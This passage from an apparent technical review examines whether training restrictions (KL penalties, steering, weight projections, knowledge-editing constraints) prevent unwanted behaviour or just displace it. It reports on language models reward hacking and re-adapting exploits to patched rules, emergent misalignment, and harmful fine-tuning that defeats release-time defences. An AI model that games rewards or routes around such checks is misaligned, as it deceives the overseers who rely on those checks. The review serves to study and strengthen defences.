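| No defence | 18.8% | 35.7% | 30.3% | 44.4% |
| KL penalty | 1.6% | 19.2% | 2.8% | 18.7% |
| Preventative steering | 0.8% | 22.8% | 0.6% | 13.1% |
| Inoculation prompting | 11.5% | 34.6% | 4.5% | 31.7% |
| Mixed-in data, random | 2.2% | 35.5% | 5.2% | 41.2% |
| Mixed-in data, selected | 1.0% | 36.3% | 4.5% | 40.7% |

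The selected data are examples that deliberately misaligned models predict much worse than an aligned model does, excluding refusals. These examples reduced broad misalignment without stopping the model from learning the narrow task. Steering reduced misalignment further in both models but also prevented much of the narrow learning. In the smaller model, the researchers also tried penalizing the distance between new and original activations, which had no effect. The penalty may have been too weak, since they tested strengths only up to 1 and saw little difference between them.

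Performance losses on harmless tasks varied more. With a KL penalty, the model could not learn arithmetic in which the operators had swapped meanings, scoring at most 1%, compared with 30–38% after ordinary fine-tuning. The same penalty did not hurt the model when it learned to answer questions in Faroese, where it scored 44.6%, compared with 41.6% without the penalty.

Preventative steering did well on both of those tasks but failed in reinforcement learning on school mathematics. A 3-billion-parameter model improved from 66.3% to 90.7% without steering, but ended at 66.0% with weak steering and 38.3% with strong steering. The added vector probably damages the answers that the model writes and then learns from. The model reached 87.7% with the KL penalty and 91.3% with mixed-in data.

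In their own comparison, Ustaomeroglu and Qu found that BLOCK-EM offered a better balance than KL penalties, preventative steering and inoculation prompting. They did not include mixed-in data, and Kaczér and colleagues did not include BLOCK-EM, so neither group compared the two leading methods with each other.

Another group benchmarked seven methods for selective generalization, their term for getting a model to extend some of what it learns to new situations but not the rest. They trained Qwen3-8B on bad medical advice and gave each method about 300 examples of good behaviour. A KL penalty computed on these examples did better than more elaborate methods, including gradient projection. Mixing the examples into the training data prevented misalignment only when they were weighted so heavily that the model learned the medical task less well.

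This seems to contradict Kaczér and colleagues, whose 5% of added data was also about 270 examples. One likely reason is the quality of the examples. The benchmark's examples came from a dataset of preferred and rejected answers, and even some of the preferred answers were poor. A more varied safety dataset worked better.

The KL penalties were also computed on different data. Kaczér and colleagues used the flawed training data, where the penalty discourages the change that the task requires. The benchmark used other examples, as Soligo and colleagues did, so the model could change its medical answers with little penalty.

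However, a small set of examples may not protect behaviour far beyond the subject they cover. In the benchmark's second task, a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model learned to find greatest common divisors from conversations in which the user's proposed answers were always right. It became better at mathematics but also began to confirm wrong answers, including some about medicine and capital cities. Examples of correcting users about capital cities did not stop it from agreeing with wrong divisors; only examples of correcting them about divisors did.

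## Editing a fact without disturbing others

The narrowest change a developer might want to make to a model is updating a single fact, for example after a company appoints a new chief executive. Knowledge editing methods do this by directly altering a small part of the model's weights, and researchers usually judge them by whether the model then gives the new answer to a prompt about the fact. An edit can pass that test but be so large that it damages unrelated facts. It can also tie the new answer to a name, so that the model produces the answer whenever the name appears but draws no other conclusions from the new fact. The restrictions used in knowledge editing mostly address the damage to unrelated facts.

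### A matrix as a store of facts

Each feed-forward block in a transformer ends with a matrix W that turns a list of activations k into an output v = Wk. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng, Bau and colleagues, 2022) treats W as a store of facts. The key k identifies a subject such as the Space Needle, and the value v contains the stored information about it.

"Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT" used causal tracing to choose where to edit. Adding noise to the subject's name in 1,000 factual prompts lowered the probability that the language model GPT-2 XL gave the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring a single middle-layer activation at the end of the name, taken from a run without noise, recovered 8.7 of those points. Feed-forward blocks contributed more to this recovery than attention did.

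Their editing method, ROME, changes W in one middle layer. It takes the average key k* for the name in various contexts and uses gradient descent to find a value v* that would make the model give the new answer. Among all matrices that map k* exactly to v*, it chooses the one that least disturbs the existing pairs of keys K and values V, measured by ‖ŴK − V‖². The solution is

Ŵ = W + r(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ / (k*ᵀC⁻¹k*)

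where r = v* − Wk* is the required change. The matrix C = KKᵀ describes how heavily existing keys use each direction, and Meng and colleagues estimate it from Wikipedia text. For any other key k, the edit changes the output by αr, with

α = k*ᵀC⁻¹k / (k*ᵀC⁻¹k*)

ROME stores a new fact by changing a weight matrix W so that k*, the key for the fact's subject, maps to a new value. The edit also shifts the output for every other key by some multiple α of the shift at k*. Ideally α would be 0 for unrelated subjects and 1 for other names for the same subject. Suppose that keys have two entries, that their uncentered covariance C is diagonal with entries 100 and 1, and that k* = (1, 1). The smallest change to W that stores the new fact gives α = 0.5 for both (1, 0) and (0, 1). ROME gives about 0.01 for (1, 0), the direction that existing facts use heavily, and about 0.99 for (0, 1).

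*Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022) extended this to many facts at once, spread over several layers. The method, MEMIT, no longer requires an exact fit. It minimizes

‖ΔK₁ − R‖² + λ‖ΔK₀‖²

where Δ is the change to W, K₁ contains the new facts' keys, R the changes they require, and K₀ a sample of keys to preserve. Inserting 10,000 facts into GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, took about seven and a half hours.

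Damage still builds up over successive edits. *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) reports that neighbouring facts changed more and more over a sequence of MEMIT edits to GPT-J, and that ROME was more vulnerable than MEMIT to single edits that destabilized the whole model.

### Where a fact is and where to edit it

Causal tracing was a poor guide to the best layer to edit. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) traced 652 facts in GPT-J and edited each at nine layers. At layer 6, ROME's default for this model, edits were slightly less successful for facts that tracing located there (a correlation of −0.13). Across layers, the choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%.

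These percentages partly reflect a ceiling effect. ROME achieved more than 96% of the possible increase in the new answer's probability at every tested layer except the last, so tracing had little variation left to explain. This also shows that an edit at almost any layer can override a fact. Hase and colleagues then designed a version of the editing task to match causal tracing as closely as possible. Tracing predicted success in that version, but always editing the same early-to-middle layer still worked better than choosing the layer by tracing.

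An edit only needs to write a signal that later layers will turn into the new answer. It does not have to replace what the model has stored, so the old fact may survive elsewhere in the model.

### AlphaEdit's projection

MEMIT weighs new facts against old ones. Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *AlphaEdit*, tried to avoid this trade-off with an allow-list projection. They looked for a projector P with PK₀ = 0, because then

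(W + ΔP)K₀ = WK₀ + ΔPK₀ = WK₀

and the outputs on the preserved keys stay the same whatever Δ is. To build P, they compute the eigenvectors of K₀K₀ᵀ. If an eigenvector u has eigenvalue zero, then

‖K₀ᵀu‖² = uᵀK₀K₀ᵀu = 0

so u is at right angles to every preserved key. With these eigenvectors as the columns of U, the projector is P = UUᵀ. AlphaEdit then chooses Δ to minimize

‖ΔPK₁ − R‖² + ‖ΔPKₚ‖² + λ‖ΔP‖²

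where Kₚ contains the keys of earlier edits and λ is normally 1.

In practice, K₀ contains 100,000 keys sampled from Wikipedia, while each key in Llama-3-8B has 14,336 entries. Hardly any direction is at right angles to that many keys, so Fang and colleagues also allow directions with eigenvalues up to 0.01. The guarantee then weakens to

‖ΔPK₀‖² ≤ 0.01‖ΔP‖²

This keeps the disturbance small only if the update itself is small, and the penalty λ‖ΔP‖² is what limits the update's size.

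In the original experiments, AlphaEdit inserted facts much more reliably than MEMIT on some models. The main dataset, CounterFact, consists of false facts to insert. After 2,000 such edits to Llama-3-8B, the new answer was more likely than the old one for 98.9% of the facts with AlphaEdit and 65.7% with MEMIT. On GPT-J, MEMIT already reached 98.6%. Despite the projection, AlphaEdit also disturbed neighbouring facts. Llama-3-8B preferred the right answer on 89.5% of them before editing and 67.9% afterwards.

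### Switching the projector off

*FisherEdit* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, October 2026) examined how much of AlphaEdit's success comes from the projection. It found that only a few dozen directions exceed the default threshold. The projection P is therefore almost the identity matrix, which would leave an update unchanged.

Disabling the projector while keeping everything else the same gave nearly the same results on Llama-3-8B as the full method over most of the range of λ. Changing λ had a much larger effect. With λ = 0.00001, the updates grew by many orders of magnitude as edits accumulated, and performance collapsed, whereas the updates stayed bounded when λ was at least 0.001.

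Lowering the threshold so that the projector blocked more directions protected neighbouring facts better, but many more edits failed. The two-entry example shows why they fail. Suppose the new key is (1, 0.1), which lies mostly along the heavily used direction, and λ = 1. Without a projector, the penalized edit achieves 50% of the required change. If the projector blocks the first direction, the edit achieves only 1%, because the projector removes most of the new key.

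The table shows results after 975 CounterFact edits to Llama-3-8B, made in batches of up to 100. Efficacy is the share of edited prompts for which the new answer is more likely than the old one, and generalization is the same measure on rephrased prompts. Specificity is the share of neighbouring facts for which the right answer remains more likely than the inserted one.

| Method | Efficacy | Generalization | Specificity | Average |
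|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEMIT | 48.0% | 47.6% | 52.5% | 49.4% |
| AlphaEdit, λ = 1 (default) | 99.8% | 90.2% | 73.3% | 87.7% |
| AlphaEdit, λ = 0.001 | 99.9% | 90.8% | 75.0% | 88.5% |
| Uniform penalty, no projector, λ = 0.001 | 99.9% | 91.0% | 72.2% | 87.7% |
| FisherEdit, λ = 0.001 | 99.9% | 90.9% | 75.7% | 88.8% |

A model that chose between the two answers at random would score about 50% on every measure, so MEMIT's scores suggest that its edits ruined the model. A uniform penalty without a projector does as well on average as AlphaEdit with its default settings. However, when both use a λ of 0.001, AlphaEdit's specificity is 2.7 points higher. These are single runs, but they suggest that the projector helps a little, at least at this penalty strength.

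Protecting earlier edits also matters. In *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) added this protection to the eight methods they compared with AlphaEdit, including MEMIT. With it, MEMIT produced the new answer for 98.2% of 2,000 CounterFact edits to Llama-3-8B, compared with 95.6% for AlphaEdit. Much of AlphaEdit's original lead may therefore have come from parts of the method other than its projection.

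To measure what a restriction contributes, researchers need to switch it off and keep everything else the same. A new method often combines a restriction with a penalty, smaller updates or a changed objective, so comparing it with older methods cannot separate their effects. For instance, Safe LoRA and the projection that Deng and colleagues used against reward hacking both appear to shrink updates as well as restrict their directions. The test is still needed when a method comes with a proof. AlphaEdit's proof is correct for directions with eigenvalue zero, but nearly all the directions that its projector allows have small positive eigenvalues.

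### Penalizing changes to sensitive weights

AlphaEdit's penalty treats all weights alike. FisherEdit drops the projector and makes changes to sensitive weights more expensive, by minimizing

‖ΔK₁ − R‖² + ‖ΔKₚ‖² + λ Σᵢⱼ FᵢⱼΔᵢⱼ²

where Fᵢⱼ is the Fisher information of each weight. The idea comes from elastic weight consolidation, which *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* (2016) introduced for networks that learn tasks in sequence. That paper describes what a network has learned from its first task as a probability distribution over the weights. It approximates this distribution by a Gaussian centred on the trained weights, with the Fisher information as the precision (the inverse of the variance) of each weight. The data from the first task leave little uncertainty about a weight with high precision, so moving it is costly.

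For editing, Yang and colleagues justify the same penalty as an estimate of the KL divergence between the original and edited models' predictions, which for small changes is approximately

½ Σᵢⱼ FᵢⱼΔᵢⱼ²

if one ignores interactions between weights. Suppose an edit needs two weights to change by a total of 1, and their Fisher information is 4 and 1. A uniform penalty changes each by 0.5, at a cost of ½(4 × 0.25 + 0.25) = 0.625. The Fisher penalty changes them by 0.2 and 0.8, at a cost of 0.4.

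They estimate F from 1,000 multiple-choice questions, which took 18 minutes, compared with almost 11 hours to prepare AlphaEdit's projector. The objective is quadratic, so each row of Δ has an exact solution and no gradient descent is needed for this step:

δᵢ = eᵢK₁ᵀ(K₁K₁ᵀ + KₚKₚᵀ + λDᵢ)⁻¹

Here eᵢ is the corresponding row of R, and Dᵢ is a diagonal matrix of that row's Fisher values.

FisherEdit's average on Llama-3-8B is 1.1 points higher than AlphaEdit's with default settings, and it was higher in each of three runs with the edits in different orders. But most of the difference disappears when AlphaEdit uses λ = 0.001, and the remaining 0.3 points are about equal to the standard deviation between runs. FisherEdit's lead over the best-tuned AlphaEdit was larger on two other models, at 1.9 points on Qwen2.5-7B and 1.0 on Olmo-3-7B.

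The Fisher values carry useful information. Replacing them with random numbers worsened efficacy, generalization and specificity. Replacing only the largest 1% with the layer's median removed about half of their specificity advantage over a uniform penalty.

The sensitivity estimates also stayed fairly accurate as the model changed. After 1,000 edits, 72% to 75% of the weights first ranked in the most sensitive tenth were still there, and updating the estimates after every batch slightly lowered the average score. By contrast, *EvoEdit* (Lyu, Gu and colleagues, 2025) argues that AlphaEdit's fixed projector becomes outdated. Because the projector does not exclude the keys of earlier edits, the penalty on disturbing them grows with every batch and leaves less freedom for new facts. EvoEdit removes those keys' directions from the allow list after each batch and reports better stability over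 up to 10,000 edits.

### More edits and other models

Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, closely reproduced the original results for efficacy, generalization and specificity after 2,000 edits. They then continued to 10,000 edits on four models. At 5,000 edits, efficacy had fallen to 48–49% in all four, which is about chance. At 10,000, it was still about 48% in two models but had risen to 69% in Llama-3-8B and 98% in GPT-J.

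Suresh and Hariharan leave open whether GPT-J's strange recovery is real or an artifact of the evaluation. Tests of general ability show a more gradual decline. Over the 10,000 edits, Llama-3-8B's score fell from about 0.6 to near 0.1 on MMLU and from above 0.8 to below 0.1 on yes-or-no reading questions. Its ability to distinguish requests it should refuse from harmless ones also declined sharply after about 5,000 edits. GPT-J lost much less, though it started from lower scores on some tests.

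AlphaEdit also worked on some newer models but not on others. It reached 99.8% efficacy on Qwen2.5-3B but only 45.3% on Gemma-2-2B. Gemma-2 rescales the output of each feed-forward block before adding it to the residual stream, which may invalidate AlphaEdit's assumption that a change to W reaches later layers unaltered. On Phi-3, efficacy was 48.9%, but the model had scored 46.4% before any edits. An unedited model should strongly prefer the old answers, so the test may not have worked on Phi-3.

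The standard scores can also miss damage to the text a model writes. After 2,000 edits, the models' text was often incoherent even though the probabilities of the new answers matched the published results. Correcting a suspected fault in the text-generation code helped the unedited models but not the edited ones. Suresh and Hariharan could not determine whether the remaining incoherence comes from the code or the editing.

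### Answers tied to a name

An edit that leaves other facts alone may still change only the model's response to a name. Liu and colleagues tested for this by editing a model with either a statement or its negation, then prompting it with both forms. One of their examples changes the native language of the French actress Danielle Darrieux to English. The table shows how often Llama-3-8B produced the inserted answer across 2,000 CounterFact edits.

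| Edit | Test prompt ends with | MEMIT | AlphaEdit |
|---|---|---|---|
| "… is English" | "is" | 98.2% | 95.6% |
| "… is English" | "is not" | 69.4% | 73.1% |
| "… is not English" | "is not" | 97.8% | 96.0% |
| "… is not English" | "is" | 81.5% | 83.0% |

Even when the edit stated that her language was *not* English, the model usually completed the positive sentence with "English". The other seven methods behaved similarly. On one of the four datasets, though, edits that stated the fact positively gave better results. There, AlphaEdit's model produced the inserted answer after "is not" only 4.2% of the time, compared with 65.4% after "is".

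The test would be more informative with the unedited model as a baseline. If that model often completes "is not" with "French", part of the failure comes from its poor handling of negation rather than from the edit.

The failure is unsurprising given how these methods work. They change the value retrieved at the last word piece of the name, and a language model reads from left to right, so words after the name cannot affect the key. "Darrieux is" and "Darrieux is not" therefore share a key and retrieve the same edited value, and only later processing can distinguish them. No projection or penalty on W can treat the two prompts differently at that point. The usual tests with rephrased prompts don't detect the problem because they keep the wording of the subject's name, as Hase and colleagues note of CounterFact.

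Liu and colleagues also asked edited models whether the inserted statement was true or false. With AlphaEdit, Qwen2.5-7B produced the inserted answer for 86.0% of CounterFact prompts but labeled only 31.2% of the corresponding statements true. With MEMIT, the figures were 93.4% and 37.3%. Guessing would give 50%, so the models still tended to label the new facts false, as one would expect if the old facts remained after the edits.

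Translation is a further test, because it changes the words but not the fact. In *On the Geometric Bottlenecks of Cross-Lingual Knowledge Editing*, Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) edited Llama-3.1-8B in English and tested it in other languages. With AlphaEdit, the new CounterFact answer was more likely than the old one in 97.0% of cases in English and 89.6% in German, but in only 58.7% in Hindi, 57.9% in Chinese and 54.1% in Urdu.

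Part of the reason is the quantity α from ROME's formula. When they edited layer 20 with ROME, α averaged 0.21 for the same subject's key in German but only 0.025 in Hindi, so a Hindi prompt received about a fortieth of the change. The change also pointed in the wrong direction. To compare directions, Verma and colleagues split the change r₂ that an edit made in the other language would require into two parts:

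r₂ = γr₁ + r⊥

where r₁ is the change made for English and r⊥ is at right angles to it. In Hindi, r⊥ was 0.90 times as long as r₁, and an English edit cannot supply any of it. Choosing the best layer separately for each fact reduced such mismatches only slightly.

They then trained the model to represent the same subject more similarly across languages. This raised α for Hindi from 0.025 to 0.62, but the success rate of ROME edits in Hindi barely changed, from 49.6% to 50.2%. The success rate rose from 46.7% to 59.2% in Urdu and fell from 72.6% to 61.2% in German. The model's accuracy on a multilingual reasoning test also dropped by 4 to 8 points in every language.

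## Testing whether the problem has moved

A restriction can work exactly as designed while the unwanted behaviour returns by another route. When misalignment came back around BLOCK-EM's penalty, for example, a developer who watched only the penalty would have noticed nothing. The following procedure looks for such failures:

1. Measure the unwanted outcome itself, on examples that training did not use.
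2. Search for other routes, including ones that were open before the restriction.
3. Run a matched control. Then switch the restriction off and keep everything else the same.
4. Train longer, and vary the random seed, learning rate and data.
5. If anyone might want to defeat the restriction, test it against someone who knows how it works.
6. Report the range of conditions in which it holds.

The choice of measure can change the conclusion. Lee and colleagues scored about 91,000 answers to harmful requests in two ways, by matching explicit refusals and by using a safety classifier. The two scores disagreed on 11% of the answers, and 92% of those contained no refusal but were rated safe by the classifier. A developer who counts every answer rated safe as a refusal will therefore overestimate how well refusals have survived. In unlearning, the relearning test is the corresponding measure of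 the outcome.

### Two shortcuts in one picture

*Whac-A-Mole*, a study Li and colleagues presented at a computer vision conference in 2023, is an early demonstration of why each route needs its own measurement. Their dataset, UrbanCars, consists of composite pictures of a car against a background, with another object to the car's right. The network has to classify the car as urban (a sedan, for example) or country (a truck). In the training pictures, the background matches the type of car 95% of the time, and so does the object, which might be a fire hydrant or a cow. The two vary independently, so both match in 90.25% of pictures and neither does in 0.25%.

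To measure reliance on the background, Li and colleagues took the accuracy on pictures mixed as in training and subtracted the accuracy on pictures where only the background is misleading. They did the same for the object, and for both together. The table shows these drops in percentage points. A negative drop means accuracy was higher on the misleading pictures.

| Method | Accuracy, usual mix | Drop, background misleads | Drop, object misleads | Drop, both mislead |
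|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 97.6% | 15.3 | 11.2 | 69.2 |
| Group DRO, background labels | 96.0% | 4.2 | 26.9 | 56.5 |
| Group DRO, object labels | 95.7% | 31.4 | 0.5 | 54.9 |
| Group DRO, both labels | 91.6% | 10.9 | 3.6 | 16.4 |
| Balanced groups, background labels | 92.6% | −1.3 | 36.4 | 35.8 |
| Balanced groups, object labels | 93.1% | 60.2 | −2.5 | 62.4 |
| CutMix | 96.6% | 45.0 | 4.8 | 86.5 |
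| Last Layer Ensemble | 96.7% | 2.1 | 2.7 | 5.9 |

Group DRO gives more weight to whichever group of examples has the highest loss, and balancing discards examples until all groups are equally large. When given labels for only one shortcut, both methods reduced the drop for that shortcut but at least doubled the drop for the other. CutMix, which pastes patches of one training picture into another, uses no shortcut labels and nearly tripled the drop for the background.

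Methods that guess the labels had the same problem. One of them, Just Train Twice, trains a network briefly, then trains a second with more weight on the examples the first got wrong. Giving the first network one extra pass through the data changed which shortcut the method suppressed. After one pass, the first network's answers agreed with the background 83% of the time and with the object 61%. Stopping there led to final drops of 8.1 points for the background and 13.3 for the object. After two passes, both agreement figures were about 71%, and stopping there led to drops of 23.3 points for the background and 5.3 for the object.

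Li and colleagues propose a remedy called Last Layer Ensemble, which trains a separate final layer on each kind of altered picture, such as pictures with swapped backgrounds. Another final layer estimates which alteration a new picture resembles and weights the others accordingly. This kept all three drops small, but creating the altered pictures requires knowing which kinds of shortcut exist.

Real photographs also contain shortcuts that nobody planted. In ImageNet, a standard image collection, many training photos of cartons carry a Chinese watermark. Adding a similar watermark to test photos raised an ordinary network's accuracy on cartons by 30 percentage points. Training with altered textures made the network rely less on texture, but the watermark then raised its accuracy on cartons by 36 points.

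### When the other shortcut was there all along

Alavi (2026), in *Peel, Don't Whack*, derives a condition for this effect in a simple linear model. Each feature has a strength s, and the model answers correctly exactly when

s_intended + Σ s_helpful − Σ s_misleading > 0

where the sums cover the shortcuts that remain in use. Suppose the intended feature has strength 2, the background 3 and the object 4. If only the object misleads, the total is 2 + 3 − 4 = 1, and the answer is right. After training removes the background shortcut, the total is 2 − 4 = −2, and the answer is wrong. But if both mislead, removing the background raises the total from −5 to −2. In this model, removing a shortcut can make some groups of pictures worse, but never lowers accuracy on the worst group.

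The object's strength is 4 throughout, so the model has not come to rely on it more. The background had been cancelling its effect. The three-feature example from the beginning is similar, since freezing the large shortcut multiplied both remaining weights by 2.8 and left their ratio unchanged. An apparently new route may therefore be an old one whose effect is no longer being cancelled, which is a reason to measure all known routes both before and after applying the restriction.

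The results on UrbanCars mostly fit this account. All eight runs that used labels for one shortcut were more accurate than ordinary training on pictures where both shortcuts mislead. CutMix lowered this accuracy from 28% to 10%, but it removes neither shortcut, so the account does not cover it.

Alavi also tested the prediction on composite bird photos with two planted shortcuts, a background and a watermark. Randomizing the background during training lowered accuracy from 97.3% to 93.5% on photos where only the watermark was misleading, but raised accuracy on the worst group from 66.5% to 93.4%. Randomizing both shortcuts raised worst-group accuracy to 98.2%. Alavi recommends reporting accuracy for every group, since the worst-group result alone would have hidden the loss and the loss alone would have made the method look harmful.

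Shortcuts can also compete during training. In *MiMu* (2025), a model trained on pictures with both a background and a watermark shortcut performed better than one trained with the background shortcut alone, so removing the watermark, the weaker shortcut, would have left a worse model.

A search can miss shortcuts when many of them are redundant. Alavi planted eight in one set of pictures and tested for each by randomizing it and counting how many predictions changed. This test found none of them in three of five runs, because the other seven shortcuts were usually enough to keep the prediction the same. Measuring the change in the network's score before it was converted to a yes-or-no decision revealed all eight. A search for new routes in a language model should therefore record probabilities as well as final answers.

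Such searches find only the shortcuts that someone thinks to test. When Alavi removed four of the eight shortcuts, accuracy fell by an average of 42 points on groups where only the other four mislead the network. Training against some shortcuts did not protect the network against the rest.

### Controls need their own learning rate

Matched controls can give misleading results if every run uses the same learning rate. The same is true of runs with the restriction switched off, such as those that tested AlphaEdit's projector.

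In *The Multiple Ticket Hypothesis*, Adewuyi, Okibe and Ivanov (2026) used reinforcement learning to train a random 1% of the weights in small language models, freezing the rest. They repeated this with 20 random selections of trainable weights, any two of which had almost no weights in common. Nearly all the runs matched or exceeded full training on mathematics or sorting tasks. Performance fell sharply only when fewer than about 0.01% of the weights could change.

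But these runs used a learning rate 100 times higher than full training did. At the original rate, freezing might have appeared to prevent learning when it only made learning slower. To test whether a restriction blocks a shortcut, a developer should therefore try several learning rates with the restriction in place and use the one at which the model best learns the shortcut.

### Longer training and different setups

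*A Few Steps Further* (Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues, 2026) tested defences that a developer builds into a model before releasing its weights. Some aim to make harmful fine-tuning ineffective, and others aim to make it ruin the model's general ability. The researchers applied six defences to four chat models and fine-tuned each on 9,000 harmful examples for three passes, at three learning rates. They measured harmfulness (scored from 0 to 1) and general ability at 21 points during fine-tuning.

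All 72 defended runs ended with a more harmful model than they started with, by 0.37 on average. But an increase as small as 0.02 counted, so comparing defended models with undefended ones is more informative. On Llama-3.1-8B at the highest learning rate, the defences had almost no effect by the end of the run, when the defended models scored between 0.515 and 0.527 and the undefended one scored 0.528.

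The VAA defence held throughout on one model, Zephyr-7B, where harmfulness never exceeded 0.07. However, the defended model had lost much of its general ability before the attack, scoring 42.5% compared with 66.4% for the undefended version. On Qwen3-8B, VAA's harmfulness score rose to 0.36, then fell to 0.24 as general ability dropped from 45.5% to 25.5%. Without the ability scores, the fall in harmfulness would have looked as if the defence was recovering.

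Zloczower and colleagues used one random seed and one dataset. They cite earlier work by Qi and colleagues, who overturned published conclusions about two other defences by changing the seed, training software, learning-rate schedule, prompt format or data. Studies in this field use different attacks and metrics, so *TamperBench* (2026) attempts to standardize such testing, with nine attacks on 21 models.

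These defences act only before release, whereas a freeze or projection during training applies at every step. Longer training is still a fair test of freezes and projections, because it also exposed the limits of BLOCK-EM and of Deng and colleagues' projection.

### Five checks for a defence

Lee and colleagues end their study of refusals with five checks for any defence that protects a particular place in a model. The table gives each check, the mistake it would catch and the result that prompted it.

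| Check | Mistake it catches | Result in the study |
|---|---|---|
| Tell the attacker about the defence | The defence works only because training had no reason to avoid it | Refusals fell to zero under both layer freezing and removal of the two largest directions |
| Report a range | One favourable test stands in for all conditions | Freezing preserved Llama's refusals with five harmful examples but not with 100 |
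| Test harmless requests | The model refuses nearly everything | One repair restored 98% of refusals, but the model also refused 66% of harmless requests |
| Compare with an equally large change | The size of the change did the work, and the chosen directions did not | Against two adaptive attacks, shrinking the update worked as well as a projection like Safe LoRA's |
| Give the defender a warning sign | The defence fails without anyone noticing | A detector flagged only three of 14 failed repairs |

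Safe LoRA's original evaluation did not compare its projection with shrinking the update by an equal amount. In that comparison, the projection did better against ordinary harmful fine-tuning, so the directions it used made some difference. The advantage disappeared when the attacker took the defence into account during training.

How to make an attack account for a restriction depends on when the restriction is applied. If a freeze is in place during training, the optimizer already computes its gradients with the freeze included, so ordinary training is a weak adaptive test. A repair applied after training doesn't affect those gradients, so testing it requires adding a term to the attacker's loss, as Lee and colleagues did to spread the update over many directions.

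The five checks do not show where the damage went. Finding that out takes a new search in the models trained under the restriction.

### The nearest unblocked strategy

Arbital's *Nearest unblocked strategy*, by the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky, is an older theoretical statement of the problem. It describes an agent that chooses plans by their score on some measure U. The highest-scoring plan, X, turns out to be harmful, so the programmers subtract a penalty P that covers X. The highest-scoring plan is now often X′, which is similar to X but not covered by P.

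In the running example, programmers want an AI to make people happy, and it plans to do so by giving them heroin. When the programmers penalize this, it plans to use cocaine instead, and when they penalize known drugs, it looks for a new one. Later it considers paying humans to administer the heroin, and then advertising the drug. Each penalty works until the AI becomes capable enough to consider more options.

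Arbital lists three preconditions:

- The system searches in a way that can find a similar option when the first is blocked.
- The domain is too rich for anyone to list all the similar options.
- Nobody has given the system an exact definition of what is valuable.

The proposed alternative is to approve the strategies the agent may use instead of listing those it may not, as an allow list does. Paul Christiano, who helped develop training from human feedback, agreed in a comment on the entry that maximizing something and penalizing the bad solutions looked "totally doomed", but he doubted for that reason that anyone would build such a system. Training with reward penalties for flagged hacks is roughly such a system.

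Gradient descent follows whatever slope the restriction leaves, without comparing solutions. In a linear model, it still ends at the allowed solution closest to the one that unrestricted training reaches, as it does in the three-feature example when the large shortcut is frozen.

In a deep network, the problem is not guaranteed to move to the nearest layers that are free to change. In Lee and colleagues' Llama model, the damage moved well past those layers, so checking only the nearest ones can miss it.

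Gradient descent can also miss loopholes that a planner would find. In reinforcement learning, the optimizer can reinforce a hack only after the model has produced it. If the probability of a hack is one in a billion per answer, a run with a million answers will almost certainly not contain it. The run_tests() loophole, by contrast, was common enough before training for the optimizer to find it. An agent that chooses plans by reasoning could use a rare hack without having tried it.

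But a language model can also reason in the text it writes, and training then reinforces whatever earns the reward. *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026) simulated institutions that repeatedly patched the loopholes a model exploited. Over 100 rounds, the number of loopholes found kept growing. In the drug patent and credit card environments, the model reused the same underlying exploit and adapted it to the wording of the patch. The model continued to exploit loopholes unless a patch repaired the reward itself.

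Yudkowsky's argument therefore applies best to reinforcement learning with models that can reason about their rules. In supervised fine-tuning on fixed answers, the problem can move without any search, as long as the loss still has a gradient in the parameters that are free to change.

### Conditions that favour displacement or closure

A shortcut is more likely to move elsewhere when many different sets of weights can learn it. If a random 1% of the weights is enough to learn mathematics from a reward, a restriction that leaves half of a model trainable probably leaves many ways to learn a shortcut too. A restriction is more likely to work when the unwanted result depends on a few directions that the intended task hardly uses, as in Shin and colleagues' video models.

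A developer can get a rough idea of the remaining routes to a shortcut before training. *Label-free steering* (2026) separately trained nine sets of 3,584 parameters, each in a single layer of a language model, and calculated the squared length of the gradient within each set. Sets with larger values learned better, with a rank correlation of 0.92. To apply this to a shortcut, a developer could calculate the gradient toward the unwanted behaviour and measure how much of it lies within the parameters the optimizer can still change.

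A small remainder predicts slow learning, but learning can still happen. In the two-number model of refusals, r = a × b with a = 2 and b = 4, the gradient is (4, 2), with a squared length of 20. Freezing a leaves 4 of the 20, or 20%, but training still removed the refusals. Even a remainder that starts at zero can grow during training, as in Springer and colleagues' example of drift.

Displacement is also more likely when the unwanted result still earns the reward or lowers the loss. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) discusses a theorem by Skalse and colleagues about limiting the set of policies, or ways of behaving, that an agent may choose from. If that set contains an open region, in which every sufficiently small change of behaviour is allowed, the limit cannot rule out reward hacking. This is roughly because some small change within the region raises the proxy reward while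 lowering the true one.

A limit on KL divergence leaves such a region. Freezing weights might not, because it can remove whole directions of change, but a restriction can still be unsafe when the theorem doesn't apply to it. The theorem also shows only that a bad trade exists, not that training will find it.

A restriction is more likely to close a shortcut when the optimizer can do well without it, as with the easier programming problems in Wu and Tang's experiments, or when preventative steering removes the incentive to learn it.

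The problem is more likely to move during long training, because the effects of small remaining gradients have time to add up. An opponent also makes this more likely, because they can choose the training length, data and learning rate.

### When to change the data or the objective instead

A restriction is a poor substitute for a repair that the developer can make directly. The experiments suggest the following choices.

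- **The bad examples are identifiable before training.** Remove them. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), filtering hacks out of the initial fine-tuning data kept hacking near zero throughout later reinforcement learning, and the true reward reached about 0.78.
- **The loophole is in the environment.** Close it there. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) reports that better-protected tests, tighter file access and similar changes cut the rate of exploits by language-model agents from 6.5% to 0.8%, while their task success stayed at about 83%.
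- **A monitor catches nearly every kind of bad result.** Penalize those results in the reward. If the monitor misses a whole kind, the penalty may only replace detected hacks with undetected ones, so routing the updates is worth trying.
- **The shortcut and the intended features always occur together.** Collect examples in which they come apart, because a penalty on the weights may favour the wrong one.

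Hong, Papanikolaou and Parbhoo studied that last problem in linear models in *Do Regularization Methods for Shortcut Mitigation Work As Intended?* (2025). They penalized all features except those already known to cause the outcome. This worked when the shortcut was correlated only with the known causes, but when it was correlated with unknown causes, three of the four penalties increased the model's reliance on the shortcut.

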